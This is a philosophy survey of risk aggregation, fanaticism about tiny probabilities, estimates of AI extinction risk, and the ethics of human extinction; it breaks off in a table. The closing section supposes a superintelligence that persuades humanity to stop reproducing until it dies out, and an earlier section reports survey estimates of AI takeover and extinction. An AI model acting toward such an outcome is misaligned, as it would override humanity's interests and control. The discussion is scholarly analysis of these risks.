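Limited aggregationists have a related difficulty with repeated risks. A tree planted beside a road for its beauty is unlikely to kill anyone, but a policy of planting such trees will eventually contribute to a fatal crash. Lazar, in *Limited Aggregation and Risk*, wants to permit the trees without letting headaches outweigh a high risk of death to one person. A pure ex post view may allow each tree but forbid the policy. A pure ex ante view allows the policy, but it also implies that we should spare one person a 50% risk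 of death rather than spare any number of people a one-in-ten-million risk, even if the smaller risks would kill many more people.

Lazar's solution combines the two. He compares one person's risk with the expected outcome for others by asking how much risk someone could have a duty to bear to prevent that outcome. Nobody has to accept a 90% risk of death to spare others any number of headaches, but Lazar thinks a person might have to accept a one-in-10,000 risk to prevent nine million headaches. This gives sensible answers in his cases, but only because many people's interests can together outweigh one person's claim. Those who rejected full aggregation because they wanted to compare people one at a time may find that unacceptable.

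In *Limits to Aggregation and Uncertain Rescues*, Steuwer (2021) argues that ex post versions of limited aggregation face a dilemma. Suppose Anne is trapped in a mine, and the money for her rescue could instead cure a vast number of sore throats. A supporter of the ex post view must decide whether the sore throats count.

- **Suppose we decide separately for each possible outcome.** If there is a tiny chance that Anne is already dead, the sore throats count in that outcome because nothing competes with them. With enough of them, they outweigh her rescue even when she is almost certainly alive.
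- **Suppose we ignore minor claims whenever someone might die.** We must then attempt the rescue however slim the hope, even if the money could relieve many people's chronic pain.

Steuwer considers discounting Anne's claim by its probability before deciding which other claims count. This fails when the danger is spread over many people. If there is a 50% chance that one unknown person among 10,000 on a sinking ship is still alive, each has only a one-in-20,000 chance of being that survivor. Small benefits to others may then count, although they would not count against a 50% chance of saving a named passenger. Steuwer concludes that these difficulties strengthen the case for the ex ante view.

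### New Yorkers and Texans

In Francis's main case, there is a one-in-10,000 chance that eight million New Yorkers will all die, while 100 Texans face certain death. We know everyone's name, and we can either save the Texans or remove the risk to the New Yorkers. A full aggregator compares 800 expected deaths with 100 and saves the New Yorkers. On the standard ex ante view, a New Yorker with forty years left stands to lose about a day and a half of life in expectation, which is too little to count against a death. Many ex post views also favour the Texans, because probably nobody in New York will die.

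Francis would save the New Yorkers. He starts with the lottery that was certain to kill 800 of them. If we should save those 800 rather than Ted, a one-in-10,000 risk of death must count against a certain death. Linking the risks, so that either all eight million die or none do, leaves each person's risk the same. Francis holds that the force of a claim cannot depend on how many other people have similar claims that we could satisfy at the same time, so the New Yorkers' claims still count.

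He uses the same principle against the ex post view. Suppose 99 million people each hold one ticket in a lottery with 100 million tickets, and whoever holds the winning ticket will die. We can either stop the lottery or prevent 99 million other people from each breaking a finger. On an ex post view, we should stop the lottery, because someone will almost certainly die. But if Bill were the only player, we could surely prevent the broken fingers and leave him with a one-in-100-million risk. On the ex post view, the broken fingers stop counting against Bill's claim only because strangers hold tickets too.

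A small risk of death must therefore count against a certain death without making broken fingers irrelevant. Francis explains how by separating three senses in which a claim can be strong:

- **Aggregative strength** is how much the claim adds to its side once it counts.
- **Relevance-retaining strength** is how well the claim can go on counting when it competes with more serious ones.
- **Irrelevance-making strength** is how far the claim can stop less serious ones from counting.

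On his proposal, a person's expected loss determines both how much their claim adds to the total (its aggregative strength) and whether it can exclude weaker claims (its irrelevance-making strength). The worst harm they might suffer determines whether stronger claims can exclude theirs (its relevance-retaining strength). Each New Yorker's claim adds only a ten-thousandth of a death to the total, and it is too weak to exclude a claim to avoid a broken finger. But because the harm each of them risks is death, their claims always count against certain death, and eight million of them outweigh a hundred deaths.

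Many opponents of aggregation will dislike one consequence of the proposal. Suppose we can either prevent the death of one Californian chosen at random or prevent a migraine for everyone in Texas. Each Californian has only a tiny risk of death, so the migraines count and, if there are enough of them, outweigh the death. Joe Horton thinks a theory with this result fails as a form of limited aggregation. Francis replies that, by a rough estimate, making in-flight entertainment systems causes enough air pollution to kill between 100 and 330 people a year. Few people think it obvious that airlines should do without these systems, though they might if making them were certain to kill several people we could name. The reply makes the result easier to accept, but limited aggregation then protects known victims far better than random ones.

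### When everyone shares the risk

Extinction differs from the vaccine and lottery cases because nobody survives to enjoy a benefit while others die. The technology discussed earlier saves each of eight billion people five minutes. If we assume that each person has forty years left and that a minute of convenience is worth a minute of life, a one-in-ten-million chance that the technology kills everyone means an expected loss of about two minutes per person. The expected loss rises to about 21 minutes if the chance is one in a million.

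On the ex ante view, each person compares those figures with five minutes, as in the taxi case, and accepts the first risk but not the second. The main objections to the ex ante view also have little force here. No one is in Ted's position of being certain to die, and finding out who is in which box could not show that one person was being harmed for everyone else's benefit.

On the ex post view, one possible outcome contains eight billion deaths, each counted in full. What we should do depends on how we weigh that outcome against the much likelier one in which everyone just saves five minutes. The versions of this view that Steuwer discusses give these results.

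| Rule | Risk of 1 in 10 million | Risk of 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Ex ante: compare each person's own gain and loss | Allow | Forbid |
| Ex post: count a single claim, that someone might die | Allow | Allow |
| Ex post: decide which claims count separately for each outcome | Allow | Forbid |
| Ex post: ignore minor benefits if anyone might die | Forbid | Forbid |

The second rule weighs one person's expected loss of 21 minutes against a gain of five minutes for each of eight billion people, so it approves a trade that is bad for everyone. Steuwer criticises it for ignoring how many people would die together in cases like this. The third rule ignores the five minutes only if everyone dies, when nobody could enjoy them anyway, so it gives the same answer as an ordinary expected value calculation. The last rule is stricter, but it would forbid the technology at any risk above zero,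 and would forbid almost everything else too.

So an ex post view gives little reason to be stricter than each person would be for themselves, unless it is so strict that nobody could live by it. Another of Steuwer's examples helps explain why. Two boys are going blind. One treatment would give both a life worth 0.8. Another would give one boy a life worth 1 and the other a life worth 0.65, and each boy is equally likely to get the better result, so each can expect 0.825. Someone who cares about inequality in the outcome may prefer the first treatment, even though the second offers each boy better prospects. If the second treatment would leave both boys at 1 or both at 0.65, that reason for rejecting it would disappear. A shared risk of extinction resembles this last version, so the case for extra caution must rest on something else, such as an aversion to catastrophe or concern for people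 not yet born.

### When some people gain too little

According to the argument from everyone's ex ante advantage, we should choose an option if it gives every person better prospects than every other option. The argument succeeds for vaccine 2, and it would succeed for a risky technology that offered everyone enough to outweigh their own risk, but it fails if some people gain less than they risk.

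Suppose a technology has the taxi's 1% chance of killing everyone, so that someone with forty years left loses 4.8 months in expectation. If seven billion such people gain a benefit worth six months and another billion gain nothing, the majority come out 1.2 months ahead and the minority 4.8 months behind. A full aggregator would approve, because the net gain is 3.6 billion months. Frick's rule of minimising the strongest individual complaint would forbid the technology, since each person in the minority would lose more from having it than anyone in the majority would lose without it. A limited aggregationist would approve if 1.2 months is close enough to 4.8 for the number of people on each side to matter.

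Even under Frick's rule, a minority that stands to lose cannot always block the technology. Suppose each member of the majority gained a year and each member of the minority gained a month. Each member of the majority would lose 7.2 months if the technology were refused, while each member of the minority would lose 3.8 months if it were allowed. The majority would then have the stronger individual complaints, so the technology would be justified, although we could no longer tell everyone that it was in their own interest.

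The argument also depends on what the risky option is compared with. A fast and dangerous route to a technology may give everyone better prospects than never having it, and still be worse for many of them than a slower and safer route. The philosopher James Lenman adds that being in someone's interest justifies a risk only if those who impose it can also take reasonable precautions. Francis limits his method of assigning claims to cases in which the decision-maker and the people affected have the same information. A developer who knows that the risk is 5% can't justify a release by pointing out that people who believe it is 0.1% would expect to benefit.

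Compensation could help those who gain too little, but only if it comes early. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that the ex ante view can't explain why society owes compensation to the victims of useful but risky practices. After an extinction, nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation, but people could share the benefits beforehand. In the example where a billion people gain nothing, the other seven billion could each give up about three weeks' worth of their benefit, which would be enough to give each person in the minority five months' worth. If this transfer actually took place, everyone would have better prospects with the technology than without it.

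## Should a very small chance of a vast loss get its full expected weight?

An expected value calculation gives a one-in-a-million chance of a loss one millionth the weight of a certain loss of the same size. If losses can be of any size, even a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of a large enough loss can outweigh any certain gain. Philosophers call this consequence fanaticism, and they usually discuss it with gains in place of losses.

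Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, imagines an unarmed mugger who tries to talk Pascal out of his wallet. Pascal maximises expected value, and the ten livres in the wallet are worth one happy day to him. The mugger claims to have magic powers. Pascal puts the chance that he has them and will keep any promise he makes at one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger then promises him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days in exchange for the wallet. Pascal hands it over, because he expects to gain 100 happy days and lose one.

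When the mugger first offers Pascal large sums of money, Pascal gives the natural answer that bigger promises are less believable. This answer blocks every offer only if the probability of payment falls at least as fast as the promised reward grows. The mugger gets around it by asking how likely he is to keep any promise, however extravagant.

The arithmetic causes less trouble when the possible loss is limited. If only people alive today count and each has forty years to lose, a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of extinction is an expected loss of about a microsecond per person, which five minutes saved would easily outweigh. Fanaticism requires stakes that can grow without limit, and future generations are the usual reason to think they can.

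### The devil's tickets

Refusing to pay the mugger also has a drawback. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) describe a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth ten years that works with probability 0.999, then for one worth a hundred years with probability 0.999<sup>2</sup>, and so on. Each swap multiplies the reward by ten and cuts its probability by only 0.1%. After 50,000 swaps, the person dies that night, holding a ticket for 10<sup>50,000</sup> years that had less than one chance in 10<sup>21</sup> of working.

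Each swap looks like a good deal, but the whole series looks mad. The structure is that of the spectrum argument from a death to a headache, with probability shrinking instead of severity. Beckstead and Thomas show that every way of ranking risky options must be at least one of the following:

- **Reckless:** for any sure gain and any probability above zero, some finite prize is so large that the tiny chance of it is better.
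- **Timid:** at some point, no increase in the prize, however vast, can make up for a slight fall in its probability.
- **Intransitive:** one option can be better than a second, and the second better than a third, without the first being better than the third.

Someone who rejects transitivity to defend limited aggregation might reject it here too, but the dying person still has to choose a ticket.

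The simplest way to be timid is to put a ceiling on value. Suppose that ten billion more happy years would take someone almost to the ceiling. One bet gives them those years if a coin lands heads and an hour of misery if it lands tails. Another gives them 10<sup>80</sup> happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. The first bet can be better, because the extra years add less value than the extra second of misery takes away. A ceiling also makes the value of what we do here depend on what happened elsewhere, so ending extreme poverty on Earth would add almost no value if remote galaxies have contained enough happiness.

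For losses, timidity requires a limit on how bad things can get. Beckstead and Thomas find this even harder to believe than a limit on how good things can get, because an extra year of suffering doesn't seem less bad when many have come before it. Near the limit, a planner would also accept a vastly larger disaster to make disaster very slightly less likely.

The St Petersburg game is a problem for recklessness. The game pays 2 units if a coin first lands heads on the first toss, 4 if on the second, 8 if on the third, and so on. Its expected value is infinite, so a reckless player would trade any winnings, however large, for a new ticket. Reckless people also prefer any chance of an infinite good to any finite good. Beckstead and Thomas imagine our descendants using nearly everything they have to look for infinite value, which they are almost sure is impossible, when they could have built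 a utopia.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel blames the method instead. In *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks When Values are Huge* (2024), he argues that people can set decision theory aside when it leads to paradox without being irrational. That may be good advice for someone facing the devil, but it is less helpful to a regulator who has to decide whether a risk is small enough and needs to know when decision theory becomes unreliable.

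### A defence of fanaticism

Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, accepts the reckless option. He imagines a donor who could use $2,000 either to save one person from malaria for certain or to fund research with a tiny chance, perhaps 1 in 10<sup>100</sup>, of bringing infinitely many blissful lives into existence. Wilkinson thinks funding the research is better. He agrees that this seems wrong but doesn't trust the feeling, because people handle small probabilities badly. In one experiment he cites, subjects would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss.

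His most elaborate argument uses a principle called stochastic dominance. One option is better than another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value, and more likely to reach some level. The argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose that fanaticism is false. Then there is some sure gain, and some tiny probability, such that the tiny chance of a prize is never better than the sure gain, however large the prize.
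2. The total value of the world includes past events that neither option affects, such as life in the ancient Indus Valley. Suppose you are very unsure how good or bad those events were.
3. If your uncertainty is wide enough and has the right shape, the sure gain will rarely decide whether the total reaches a given level. A large enough prize would lift the total past almost any level. The long shot then wins by stochastic dominance.
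4. If you studied the Indus Valley until you knew exactly how good life there was, the uncertainty would disappear. Whatever you had learned, you would go back to thinking the long shot no better than the sure gain.

Opponents of fanaticism must therefore sometimes prefer a long shot even though they know that further research would change their minds whatever it found. Wilkinson finds this more absurd than fanaticism.

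But fanatics have a similar problem. A fanatic with two St Petersburg tickets has no reason to prefer the second beforehand, but would prefer it once the first had paid out, whatever the amount. Kosonen's *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (2022) argues that stochastic dominance, combined with a rule against preferences one knows one would drop, implies that fanaticism is false. The Indus Valley argument is therefore better evidence that we must give up some attractive principle than that fanaticism is true.

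Tarsney (2023) also argues in *Against Anti-Fanaticism* that nobody can satisfy the intuitions against fanaticism in full generality. Wilkinson cites earlier work by Tarsney suggesting that we are uncertain enough about the universe for stochastic dominance to favour many long shots with a chance of at least one in a billion. If so, even people who reject fanaticism may have to take one-in-a-billion chances seriously.

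### Ignoring the smallest probabilities

Another response is to treat probabilities below some threshold as zero. According to Kosonen, the eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon suggested one in 10,000, the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within a day, because reasonable people ignore that chance. His contemporary Condorcet suggested one in 144,768. In 2019, the philosopher Bradley Monton suggested one in 2 quadrillion, though he allows the threshold to vary from person to person within reason. Under Monton's threshold, Bostrom's Pascal would keep his wallet, but a slightly more trusting Pascal who gave the mugger one chance in a quadrillion would still hand it over.

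The choice of threshold matters a great deal for a shared risk of extinction. Among eight billion people, a risk just below Buffon's threshold means nearly 800,000 expected deaths, while one just below Monton's means about four millionths of a death. Buffon's argument is about a risk that one man can ignore in his own life, and it doesn't follow that a government can ignore the same risk to everybody.

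Monton argues for a threshold because we only live once. Maximising expected value does well on average over enough repetitions, but nobody lives long enough to repeat a one-in-a-quadrillion gamble until they win. Wilkinson replies that how well the world goes depends on the choices of countless people, who together provide the repetitions. That reply is weaker for extinction, because nobody could gamble again after the first loss.

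Nicholas Smith argues instead that we may ignore outcomes with a probability of zero. Because nobody can calculate probabilities exactly, he adds a margin of error ε and ignores anything less likely than that. Wilkinson replies that this new rule would need a margin of error too, which would let us ignore anything below 2ε, then 3ε, and eventually everything. Smith prefers a threshold that varies with the decision, but it can always be set below the probability of the least likely outcome, so it does not rule out fanaticism.

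Kosonen also objects that a gamble just above the threshold seems no more reasonable than one just below it, and that the result can depend on how finely we describe the possible outcomes. For example, a 1% chance of extinction can be divided by cause and date into many possibilities, each of which may be unlikely enough to ignore. Grouping outcomes by their value would solve this second problem. Beckstead and Thomas offer a more careful version that ignores the very best and very worst outcomes of each option, up to a fixed total probability, except to break ties. Kosonen objects that people who follow it can end up paying for something they could have kept for free.

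She gives an example of such a loss for a related view, on which we should ignore whatever we know won't happen. Ticket A pays a fortune for guessing all seven numbers in a lottery, and ticket B pays a modest prize for guessing at least five. You hold B and regard A as worthless. But if you learn that you have five numbers right, you no longer know that you won't get all seven, and you will want to swap B for A. Because you foresee this, you would pay now to remove the chance to swap, although you could just keep B.

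### Giving bad outcomes extra weight

Lara Buchak's *Risk and Rationality* (2013) keeps every probability but lets people give extra weight to the worse outcomes. With two possible outcomes, an option is worth

worst + *r*(*P*) × (best − worst),

where *P* is the probability of the better outcome and the function *r* describes the person's attitude to risk. If *r*(*P*) = *P*, this is ordinary expected value. If *r*(*P*) = *P*<sup>2</sup>, the person is averse to risk. A 95% chance of 110 and a 5% chance of 0 is then worth 0.95<sup>2</sup> × 110, or 99.3. That is less than a sure 100, although the expected value is 104.5.

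This version of the rule gives a small chance *p* of disaster a weight of 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>2</sup>, which is almost exactly 2*p*. The taxi passenger would therefore want the chance of a crash to be below about one in eight million, instead of one in four million. The rule changes the weight of a small chance of a gain far more, cutting one in a million to one in a trillion. Beckstead and Thomas point out that the rule still doesn't prevent recklessness. A one-in-a-million chance of a prize would be worth taking over the sure gain if the prize were more than a trillion times as good.

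Risk aversion seems to strengthen the case against risking extinction, but that assumes extinction is the worst that can happen. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, mentions an argument from risk aversion by the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, who pointed out in 2022 that survival could also lead to a long and miserable future. Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose that if humanity survives, there is a 10% chance of a long happy future worth 100 and a 2% chance of a long miserable one worth −100. Otherwise the future is middling and, like extinction, counts as 0. The expected value of survival is 8. For three outcomes, Buchak's rule starts with the worst and adds each improvement, weighted by *r* of the chance of doing at least that well:

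−100 + 0.98<sup>2</sup> × 100 + 0.1<sup>2</sup> × 100 = −2.96.

Survival now ranks below extinction, even though a happy future is five times as likely as a miserable one. Longtermists think that effects on the very long-run future are often what matters most morally. Pettigrew concludes that they may have reason to hasten extinction if they are averse to risk.

The conclusion depends heavily on the numbers. In this example, it reverses if the chance of misery is below about half a percent or if risk aversion is milder, as with *r*(*P*) = *P*<sup>1.2</sup>. Nobody has good evidence about how likely a miserable future is. Risk aversion also favours making such a future less likely, which doesn't require anyone to die. The example gives no separate weight to the eight billion people whom extinction would kill. If only they count, extinction is again close to the worst outcome, and risk aversion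 gives it more weight.

Another reply draws on the Indus Valley argument. Buchak's rule satisfies stochastic dominance, so with enough uncertainty about value elsewhere in the universe, it would rank survival above extinction here, just as expected value does. But that uncertainty would have to be vast even compared with the whole human future, and it would be odd if the case for saving humanity depended on uncertainty about the rest of the universe.

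### How likely is an AI catastrophe?

Published estimates of the risk from AI are far higher than one in a quadrillion, although people sometimes compare worries about AI with Pascal's mugging. The estimates vary widely, partly because the questions differ. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023, giving different versions of a question to different groups. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in 2022 that included AI specialists and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events.

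| Respondents | Event | Median estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | The same result, because humans cannot control AI | 10% |
| AI specialists, 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |

The second question in the table describes a narrower event than the first, so its probability can't be higher, yet its median answer was twice as high. The means were well above the medians, at 16% and 19%, because a minority of researchers gave very large figures. These surveys predate the AI systems of 2025 and 2026, so they are a better guide to how much researchers' estimates vary than to how high those estimates are now.

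Individual estimates from 2025 tend to be higher. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%, which covers more than extinction. Häggström, whose own figure is in double digits, argues that developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release a system. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with current methods, as they argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Because their claim is conditional, it isn't directly comparable with a forecast for 2100.

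Even the superforecasters' 0.38% is 38 times Buffon's threshold and implies about 30 million expected deaths. None of these figures comes from counting past cases, and a sceptic may think they are all far too high, but would need extraordinary confidence to put the probability as low as one in a billion. Someone who is 99% sure that AI poses no such danger, but who thinks the risk is 10% if that is wrong, should put the overall risk at one in a thousand. Häggström won't condemn a one-in-a-million risk of extinction on expected value alone, because he thinks such calculations are shaky, but that reason for hesitation doesn't apply to a risk of several percent.

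### The difference that one act makes

The total risk can be several percent even though any one decision barely changes it. A donor or an engineer might change the chance of extinction by one in a billion, which brings back the problem of tiny probabilities. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub asks a descendant of Pascal to buy him a pint. His argument relies on the plausible idea that everyday acts have an infinitesimal chance of affecting humanity's future, rather than on a claim to magic powers.

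A one-in-a-billion cut in the chance that everyone dies would save, on average, eight of the people now alive. The figure becomes much larger when it includes future generations. Thorstad examines Bostrom's claim that cutting the risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least a hundred million lives, even on a conservative estimate of how many people could still live. He objects that this holds only for a cut in the cumulative risk over the next billion years. For humanity to have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting that long, the risk would have to average less than about two in a million per century. Many longtermists put this century's risk at 15 to 20%. People today may be able to lower the risk in their own century, but they have much less control over it in the millions of centuries that follow.

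Whether a threshold would dismiss a one-in-a-billion change depends on what the threshold applies to. If an act lowers the chance of extinction from 5% to 4.9999999%, both figures are far above any proposed threshold, so the difference counts in full. The act is dismissed only if the threshold applies to the chance that this act decides the outcome. Applying it that way can go wrong, as Kosonen shows with an example in which an asteroid will hit the Earth unless one of many defence systems stops it. Each system has a tiny chance of success, but together they would very probably stop the asteroid. If every operator ignores their own tiny chance in order to avoid a small sacrifice, the asteroid hits.

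A delay in AI development can be divided in the same way. Suppose, for illustration, that waiting a year would lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point, spread evenly over the year. Each day of waiting would lower it by one in 36,500, which is below Buffon's threshold. A developer who applied that threshold to one day at a time would never wait, although each day of waiting would save more than 200,000 lives in expectation.

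Kosonen considers asking whether everyone's efforts together have a non-negligible chance of success. Under this test, the asteroid operators should all try, but what each ought to do now depends on what other people face, even distant people they can't influence. A delay is easier to deal with, because a company or government can decide on the whole year at once.

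## If humanity ended, for whom would that be bad?

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) compares three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Nobody disputes that each is worse than the one before, but people disagree about which difference is greater. Parfit expected most people to think it is the difference between peace and the 99% war, but he thought the difference between killing 99% and killing everyone was very much greater.

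With eight billion people alive, the 99% war would kill 7.92 billion and leave 80 million. If only the number of deaths matters, the gap between peace and this war is 99 times as large as the gap between this war and extinction. Parfit thought the second gap was larger, because the survivors could have descendants for a very long time and extinction would prevent all those lives. By one estimate that Rendall quotes, this makes extinction roughly a million times worse.

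Parfit's answer fits an impersonal view, on which good lives add value to the world even if the people living them would otherwise never have existed. On person-affecting views, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone. The simplest version counts only people who already exist. On that version, extinction is bad because these people would suffer and lose years of life, but not because future people would never be born. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, explains why many people think deaths are only part of what makes extinction terrible. Billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly and too soon, but the key difference seems to be that others will outlive them.

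### Making people happy and making happy people

The philosopher Jan Narveson summed up the opposition to the impersonal view with the slogan that we favour making people happy but are neutral about making happy people. Few of us think a couple does anything wrong by not having a child who would have been happy. Broome (2005), in *Should We Value Population?*, points out that the people saved by safer roads usually have descendants whose total welfare far exceeds their own. Yet we routinely leave those descendants out when we judge the value of road safety.

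Most people are not neutral about miserable lives, however. They think we have a strong moral reason not to have a child who would suffer so much that its life would not be worth living, but no moral reason to have a child just because its life would be good. Philosophers call this pair of judgements the procreation asymmetry.

Anyone who accepts both judgements needs to explain why the prospect of misery counts and the prospect of happiness doesn't. Frick (2014), in *Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People*, compares having a child to making a promise. I have a reason not to make a promise that I can't keep, but the fact that I could keep a promise is no reason to make it. Nobody offers to walk strangers' dogs just to increase the number of kept promises in the world. Frick's account of procreation has the same structure:

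1. Welfare matters because people matter. People do not matter merely as places where welfare can exist.
2. Our reasons to give someone a good life therefore depend on that person's existing at some time.
3. What we have reason to do is to make sure that *if* we create a person, that person's life is worth living.
4. When a child's life would unavoidably be miserable, the only way to comply is not to create the child.
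5. When a child's life would be happy, we comply whether we create the child or not, so we have no reason to prefer creating it.

Bykvist and Campbell (2025), in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, criticise the account but consider it more plausible than earlier ones. *Against Conditional Beneficence* argues that Frick conflates two distinctions. The move from the first step to the second is open to challenge, because a parent can love each child for that child's own sake and still think it would be good if there were another.

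### When a choice changes who is born

Large policies affect who meets whom and when they have children, so after a few generations, different policies will result in different people being born. This creates what Parfit called the non-identity problem. Suppose we can use up a resource quickly or conserve it. The invented numbers below show each person's lifetime welfare, where anything above zero is a life worth living.

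| Policy | Each person alive now | Each person born later |
|---|---|---|
| Use it up | 62 | 50 |
| Conserve it | 60 | 80 |

The same number of people are born later whether we conserve the resource or use it up, but they are different people. Those who get 50 because we used it up can't complain that we should have conserved it, because they would then never have existed, and their lives are well worth living. Using up the resource is better for everyone alive now and worse for nobody. Yet most people would say we should conserve it.

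A view that counts only existing people does even worse. It implies that we should use up the resource even if the same people would be born later under either policy, and even if their lives would be worth −50. It therefore also fails to explain why we shouldn't create a miserable child.

Another version counts everyone who will actually exist, whenever they live. It implies that creating miserable people is wrong, but it doesn't solve the non-identity problem, and Frick shows that it can make every choice wrong. Suppose we must create either J, who will suffer agony for 25 years, or K, who will suffer it for 50. If we create J, only J counts, so we should have spared J by creating K. By the same reasoning, if we create K, we should have created J.

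Parfit concluded in 1984 that no person-affecting principle could solve the problem without leading to what he called the Repugnant Conclusion, that a world of people with excellent lives would be worse than one with enough extra people whose lives are barely worth living. He later changed his mind, and in *Future people, the non-identity problem, and person-affecting principles* (2017) he defends wide person-affecting principles. On these principles, causing someone to have a good life benefits that person, even though never existing would not have been worse for them. Conserving the resource is then better because it gives 80 to each person who comes later, while using it up gives 50 to each of a different set of people. To resist the Repugnant Conclusion, he gives more weight to large benefits for individuals than to tiny benefits spread across vast populations.

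If existence is a benefit, though, extinction prevents an enormous number of benefits. Parfit's wide view therefore implies much the same about extinction as an impersonal view does, although it bases this conclusion on what is good for people.

Frick solves the problem without treating existence as a benefit we have reason to provide. He holds that *if* we are going to create someone, we should prefer the person whose life would go better. This favours conserving the resource but leaves open whether anyone should be born at all. Pummer also keeps the asymmetry in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*. On his view, suffering in a future life can require us not to create that life, while happiness can make creating it permissible but never required.

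These last two accounts imply that a catastrophe with survivors could be worse than extinction, because everyone born into a permanently miserable future would count, but the happy people who might have lived if humanity hadn't died out would not.

### Broome's objection to neutrality

The intuition of neutrality is Broome's name for the idea that adding a person is neither good nor bad in itself. He finds the idea attractive but has argued against it for years. These invented numbers illustrate the difficulty.

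| Outcome | Existing person | New person |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | Never exists |
| B | 50 | 40 |
| C | 50 | 55 |
| D | 45 | 55 |

If "neutral" means "equally good", A is as good as both B and C, so B and C must be equally good. But C is better than B for the new person and worse for nobody.

A defender of neutrality can reply that A and B are incomparable, like two careers too different to rank, rather than equally good. C can then be better than B although neither is better or worse than A. Broome objects that such neutrality is "greedy". Moving from A to D harms the existing person and adds someone whose existence is supposed to be neutral, so D should be worse than A. Yet D is better than B, because the new person gains 15 and the existing person loses only 5. If D were worse than A, B would also be worse than A, which neutrality rules out. So D is not worse than A, and adding a supposedly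 neutral life has cancelled out a real harm.

Greedy neutrality can even prevent us from saying that survival is better than extinction. Suppose that in the first of three outcomes, humanity dies out and the one existing person gets 10. In the second, humanity survives, that person gets 50, and ten later people get 40 each. In the third, the existing person gets 10 and the same ten later people get 50 each. The third outcome is better than the second if we compare totals, since 510 is more than 450. So if the second were better than extinction, the third would be too. But the third differs from extinction only in having ten more people, whose existence is supposed to be neutral. The second outcome is therefore not better than extinction, even though the existing person gets 40 less if humanity dies out.

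Broome suggested in a talk, summarised in Harvard University's *John Broome, "Weighing Lives"*, that this problem probably gives us reason to reject neutrality. Rejecting neutrality is hard too, because we would then have to value every future change in population. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Broome and the intuition of neutrality*, accepts greediness instead. He thinks two outcomes can be incomparable because it is permissible to prefer either one. On this view, people may reasonably disagree about whether D is worse than A.

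Counting only existing people avoids the difficulty. A, B and C are equally good, D is worse, and survival is better than extinction. The drawback is that it makes no difference whether the new person's life is worth 40 or 55.

### Reasons to regret extinction without adding up future lives

Jonathan Glover imagined a drug that would make everyone alive infertile but so happy that they would be better off overall. Nobody would die early, yet Glover thought it would be wrong to let humanity end this way. If he is right, extinction is regrettable for some reason besides the losses of existing people.

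The loss of future happiness might not explain why extinction would be bad either. Owen Clifton, whose work Queen's University describes, notes that a dystopia could contain more total happiness than a utopia, presumably because it had many more people. Extinction would matter terribly if it meant losing the utopia but not if it meant losing the dystopia, and total happiness can't explain that difference.

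In *On the survival of humanity* (2017), Frick contrasts two arguments for preserving humanity, one based on the happy lives future people would have and the other on the value of humanity itself. In his dissertation, he argues that humanity is valuable for its own sake because of its capacities for reason, morality, art and science. We try to save dying languages and rare species for their own sake, and he thinks we have a similar reason to preserve humanity.

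James Lenman objected that if more generations of white rhinos would make the world better, having more rhinos now should also make it better. Frick replies that this assumes we must respond to a valuable thing by multiplying it. We can want Aboriginal culture to survive without wanting it to have as many members as possible.

Frick thinks the difference between killing 99% of people and killing everyone matters because the survivors could carry humanity on. On this view, the difference doesn't matter more if more people might live later. Frick considers the reason to preserve humanity weighty, though other reasons can override it, for example if future lives would be too bleak to be worth living. It is much harder to say how many deaths we should accept for humanity's sake.

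Samuel Scheffler argues in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) that much of what we do depends on others living after us. Cancer research, social reform and keeping up a tradition would lose much of their point if we knew humanity was about to end. This gives existing people a stake in humanity's survival, but Frick doubts that this stake extends very far. Our personal ties and traditions fade after a few generations, while programmes to detect asteroids guard against collisions that may be thousands of years away. How much Scheffler's argument adds also depends on how extinction happens. If everyone died without warning, their projects would remain unfinished, but nobody would live through years of pointlessness.

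Contractualists ask who could object to a principle that permits extinction. Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, considers four reasons extinction might be wrong: it would prevent millions of births, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, and inflict psychological trauma. She argues that contractualism admits only the last two, which are harms to existing people. On her view, if everyone took Glover's drug willingly, the resulting extinction would not be wrong. Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, challenge Finneron-Burns's and Frick's assumptions about merely possible people.

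### Dying out and no longer existing

Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, distinguishes going extinct from being extinct, much as other philosophers distinguish dying from being dead. On what Torres calls equivalence views, only going extinct can be bad. On further-loss views, it is also bad to lose everything that humanity would have gone on to have or do. Pro-extinctionists think being extinct would be better than continuing to exist, though nearly all of them oppose killing anyone to get there. Some believe that life contains too much suffering. Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, describes a more extreme view, an antinatalism that would favour extinction even if everyone born later would be happy.

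Torres applies the distinction to two ways in which superintelligence might end humanity:

| What the AI does | Equivalence view | Further-loss view | Most pro-extinctionists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuades everyone, by good arguments, to stop having children, so that humanity dies out over 120 years | Not bad | Very bad | Very good |
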